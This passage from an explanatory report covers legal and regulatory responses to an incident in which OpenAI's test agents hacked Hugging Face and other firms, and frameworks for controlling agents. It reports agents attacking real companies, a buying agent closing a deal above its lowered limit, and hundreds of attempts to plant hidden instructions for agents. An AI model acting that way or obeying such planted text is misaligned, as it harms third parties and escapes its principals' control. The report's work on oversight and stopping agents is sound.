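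Since SB 53 did not cover the break-in, Bonta relies on two older, broader laws. One prohibits unfair business practices, and he uses it to claim that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards. The other covers public nuisances, meaning conduct that harms or endangers a community. Both allow a court to consider OpenAI's conduct and its consequences, whether or not the company complied with a specific AI rule. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Bonta wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones.

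OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told Boone that the lawsuit singles the company out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. Pusateri said OpenAI had since strengthened its safeguards and published technical and independent reports. The first point could hurt OpenAI as much as help it, because the attack was easier to foresee if every laboratory knew that agents might misbehave in this way. But failing to prevent a foreseeable attack is not automatically negligent, and the case may depend on which precautions were reasonable in July 2026. No court has ruled on this yet.

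Other states are investigating too. Attorneys general from 15 states have jointly demanded answers from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. The Alabama Attorney General (2026), a member of the coalition, issued a subpoena on 24 August.

The European Commission's AI Office has questioned OpenAI and Anthropic. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, reports that the Commission is studying their answers and could open formal investigations as early as December. The investigations would concern agents that hacked Hugging Face and three other companies, and could lead to fines of up to 3% of yearly sales.

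It is uncertain whether the AI Act applies, and Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers disagree about how far it reaches. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, which seems to describe OpenAI's test. The exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, and the agents attacked a real company, though OpenAI had not intended to test them in those conditions. According to KQED, the models involved included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable model that OpenAI had not released. The exemption fits the unreleased model better than GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale. If it covers both, developers would answer to the AI Office for the models they sell but not for the more dangerous versions they test, which often have fewer safeguards.

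The AI Office may also lack the staff for a large technical investigation. It had about 125 staff in late 2025, only some of whom work on safety or enforcement. Gardhouse and colleagues compare the Office with METR, which has about 30 employees, focuses almost entirely on evaluating the risks of agents, and pays its technical staff $200,000 to $340,000 a year. The AI Office pays $52,000 to $109,000 for senior technical roles.

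### One organisation, a federation or the open internet

A law can only require a company to do what it is able to do, and that depends on whose agents are involved. Reid and colleagues distinguish three tiers by the rules that all the interacting agents share. In singular governance, one organisation controls every agent. In federated governance, several organisations accept common rules, for example by joining a marketplace. In open environments, agents interact with unfamiliar agents, and no authority governs them all.

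| Tier | Example from the shop | What the shop can do | What it needs others for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singular governance | 50 agents that answer emails | Stop, correct or restrict every agent | Undoing effects outside the company |
| Federated governance | A buying agent that negotiates in a marketplace with suppliers' agents | Stop its own agent and require approval for large deals | Delaying deals, pausing the market and combining logs |
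| Open environments | An agent that deals with unknown sellers online | Restrict its own agent or keep it away | Checking who a seller is and whether it is reliable |

Reid and colleagues compare a federation to international aviation. A flight from Sydney to Singapore involves two national regulators and two air traffic control systems, but it is routine because both countries follow common rules.

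They also describe how a federation can fail. A company authorises its buying agent to spend $20,000 on servers. During several days of negotiation, the company notices that it meant $10,000 and lowers the limit. The agent checked its authority only at the start, so it closes the deal above the new limit. The company could have prevented this by making the agent check again before committing. Once the deal is closed, the company cannot cancel it alone and has to use the marketplace's dispute process. If the marketplace had held every deal for a day before making it final, the company would have had time to object.

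Finding out who was at fault is also harder in a federation, because each company's log covers only its own systems. Reid and colleagues suggest a shared log in which each participant signs the records of its own agents' actions. A company that signs an entry cannot later deny having made the claim, though the signature doesn't prove that the entry is true.

In an open environment there may be nobody to share a log with. Reid and colleagues advise companies to assume that any unknown agent could be hostile. In one study they cite, researchers found 506 attempts in 72 hours to plant hidden instructions for other agents on a social network for AI agents. A company can give its agent very few tools and narrow tasks, which makes it safer but much less useful, or it can deal only with agents that follow voluntary standards for identity and reputation, though the systems for checking these are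 still immature. Governments and standards bodies have the most to contribute here, because no single company can build those systems for everyone.

A company can be in a different tier than it thinks. The shop may regard its email agents as an internal system, but if a customer has her own agent write to them, the system then includes an agent the shop doesn't govern and never decided to add. The shop can still comply with a rule that makes it responsible for its own agents, but not with one that makes it responsible for the whole exchange.

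The tiers sort responsibilities, but Reid and colleagues don't measure how well most of the proposed controls work. The tiers are most useful for exposing empty promises, such as a supplier's promise of "full control" over an agent that negotiates with strangers, which no one can currently provide.

### What a company can arrange beforehand

A company can settle most questions of responsibility within its own systems before an agent starts. Reid and colleagues recommend linking every agent's identity to a named person who answers for its settings and behaviour.

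The people on watch also need the authority to act. According to Reid and colleagues, that means being able to stop an agent, pause the whole process, withdraw access to a tool, reverse actions that are not yet final, and switch to manual work. If they have to ask a manager for permission first, the manager's response time is added to their own. At the trading firm whose 200 faulty agents lose $1,000 a second, a three-minute phone call costs $180,000. The firm can avoid this by agreeing in advance not to punish anyone for stopping agents in good faith, even if the alarm turns out to be false.

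A week has 168 hours, so a company whose agents never stop needs at least five people working 40 hours each to keep one person on duty at all times. A small shop cannot afford that, but it can run its agents only during working hours or give them lower spending caps at night.

A rehearsal should test both whether the stop works and whether people understand the system. Reid and colleagues suggest picking a finished run and asking a reviewer to reconstruct what happened, why, and where somebody could have stepped in. If she needs two hours with the logs on a calm day, she will not manage it in five minutes during an emergency, so the company should plan to stop first and investigate later. They also suggest deliberately breaking something in a test system, for example by delaying replies or feeding one agent a corrupted result, to see whether the other agents contain the fault or spread it.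 When agents from several companies work together, the companies should agree on a joint plan in advance.

Outsiders also need a way to report an agent's misbehaviour and to investigate it. The first warning may come from a victim, as it did in the July attack. A company can publish an emergency contact and make sure that whoever answers can stop agents. It can also decide in advance which logs to preserve and on what terms outside investigators may see them. Bonta complains that OpenAI answered subpoenas with little beyond public information and a few dozen redacted messages. A company will find it easier to agree on fair terms before it has something to hide, whatever a court decides about that complaint.

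Few companies seem to have all of this in place, although the available surveys are not very good. In a 2025 survey of 353 IT professionals sponsored by SailPoint, which sells access management software, 44% reported having policies to secure their AI agents. Later that year, Kiteworks, which sells data security software, surveyed 225 security, IT and risk leaders, and about 60% said they could not quickly shut down a misbehaving agent. Both sponsors benefit from alarming results, and companies' use of agents has changed a good deal since then. Respondents were also judging their own employers, and those who said they could shut an agent down quickly may never have tried. A more useful survey would ask companies when they last stopped their agents on purpose and how many minutes passed before the last action ended.
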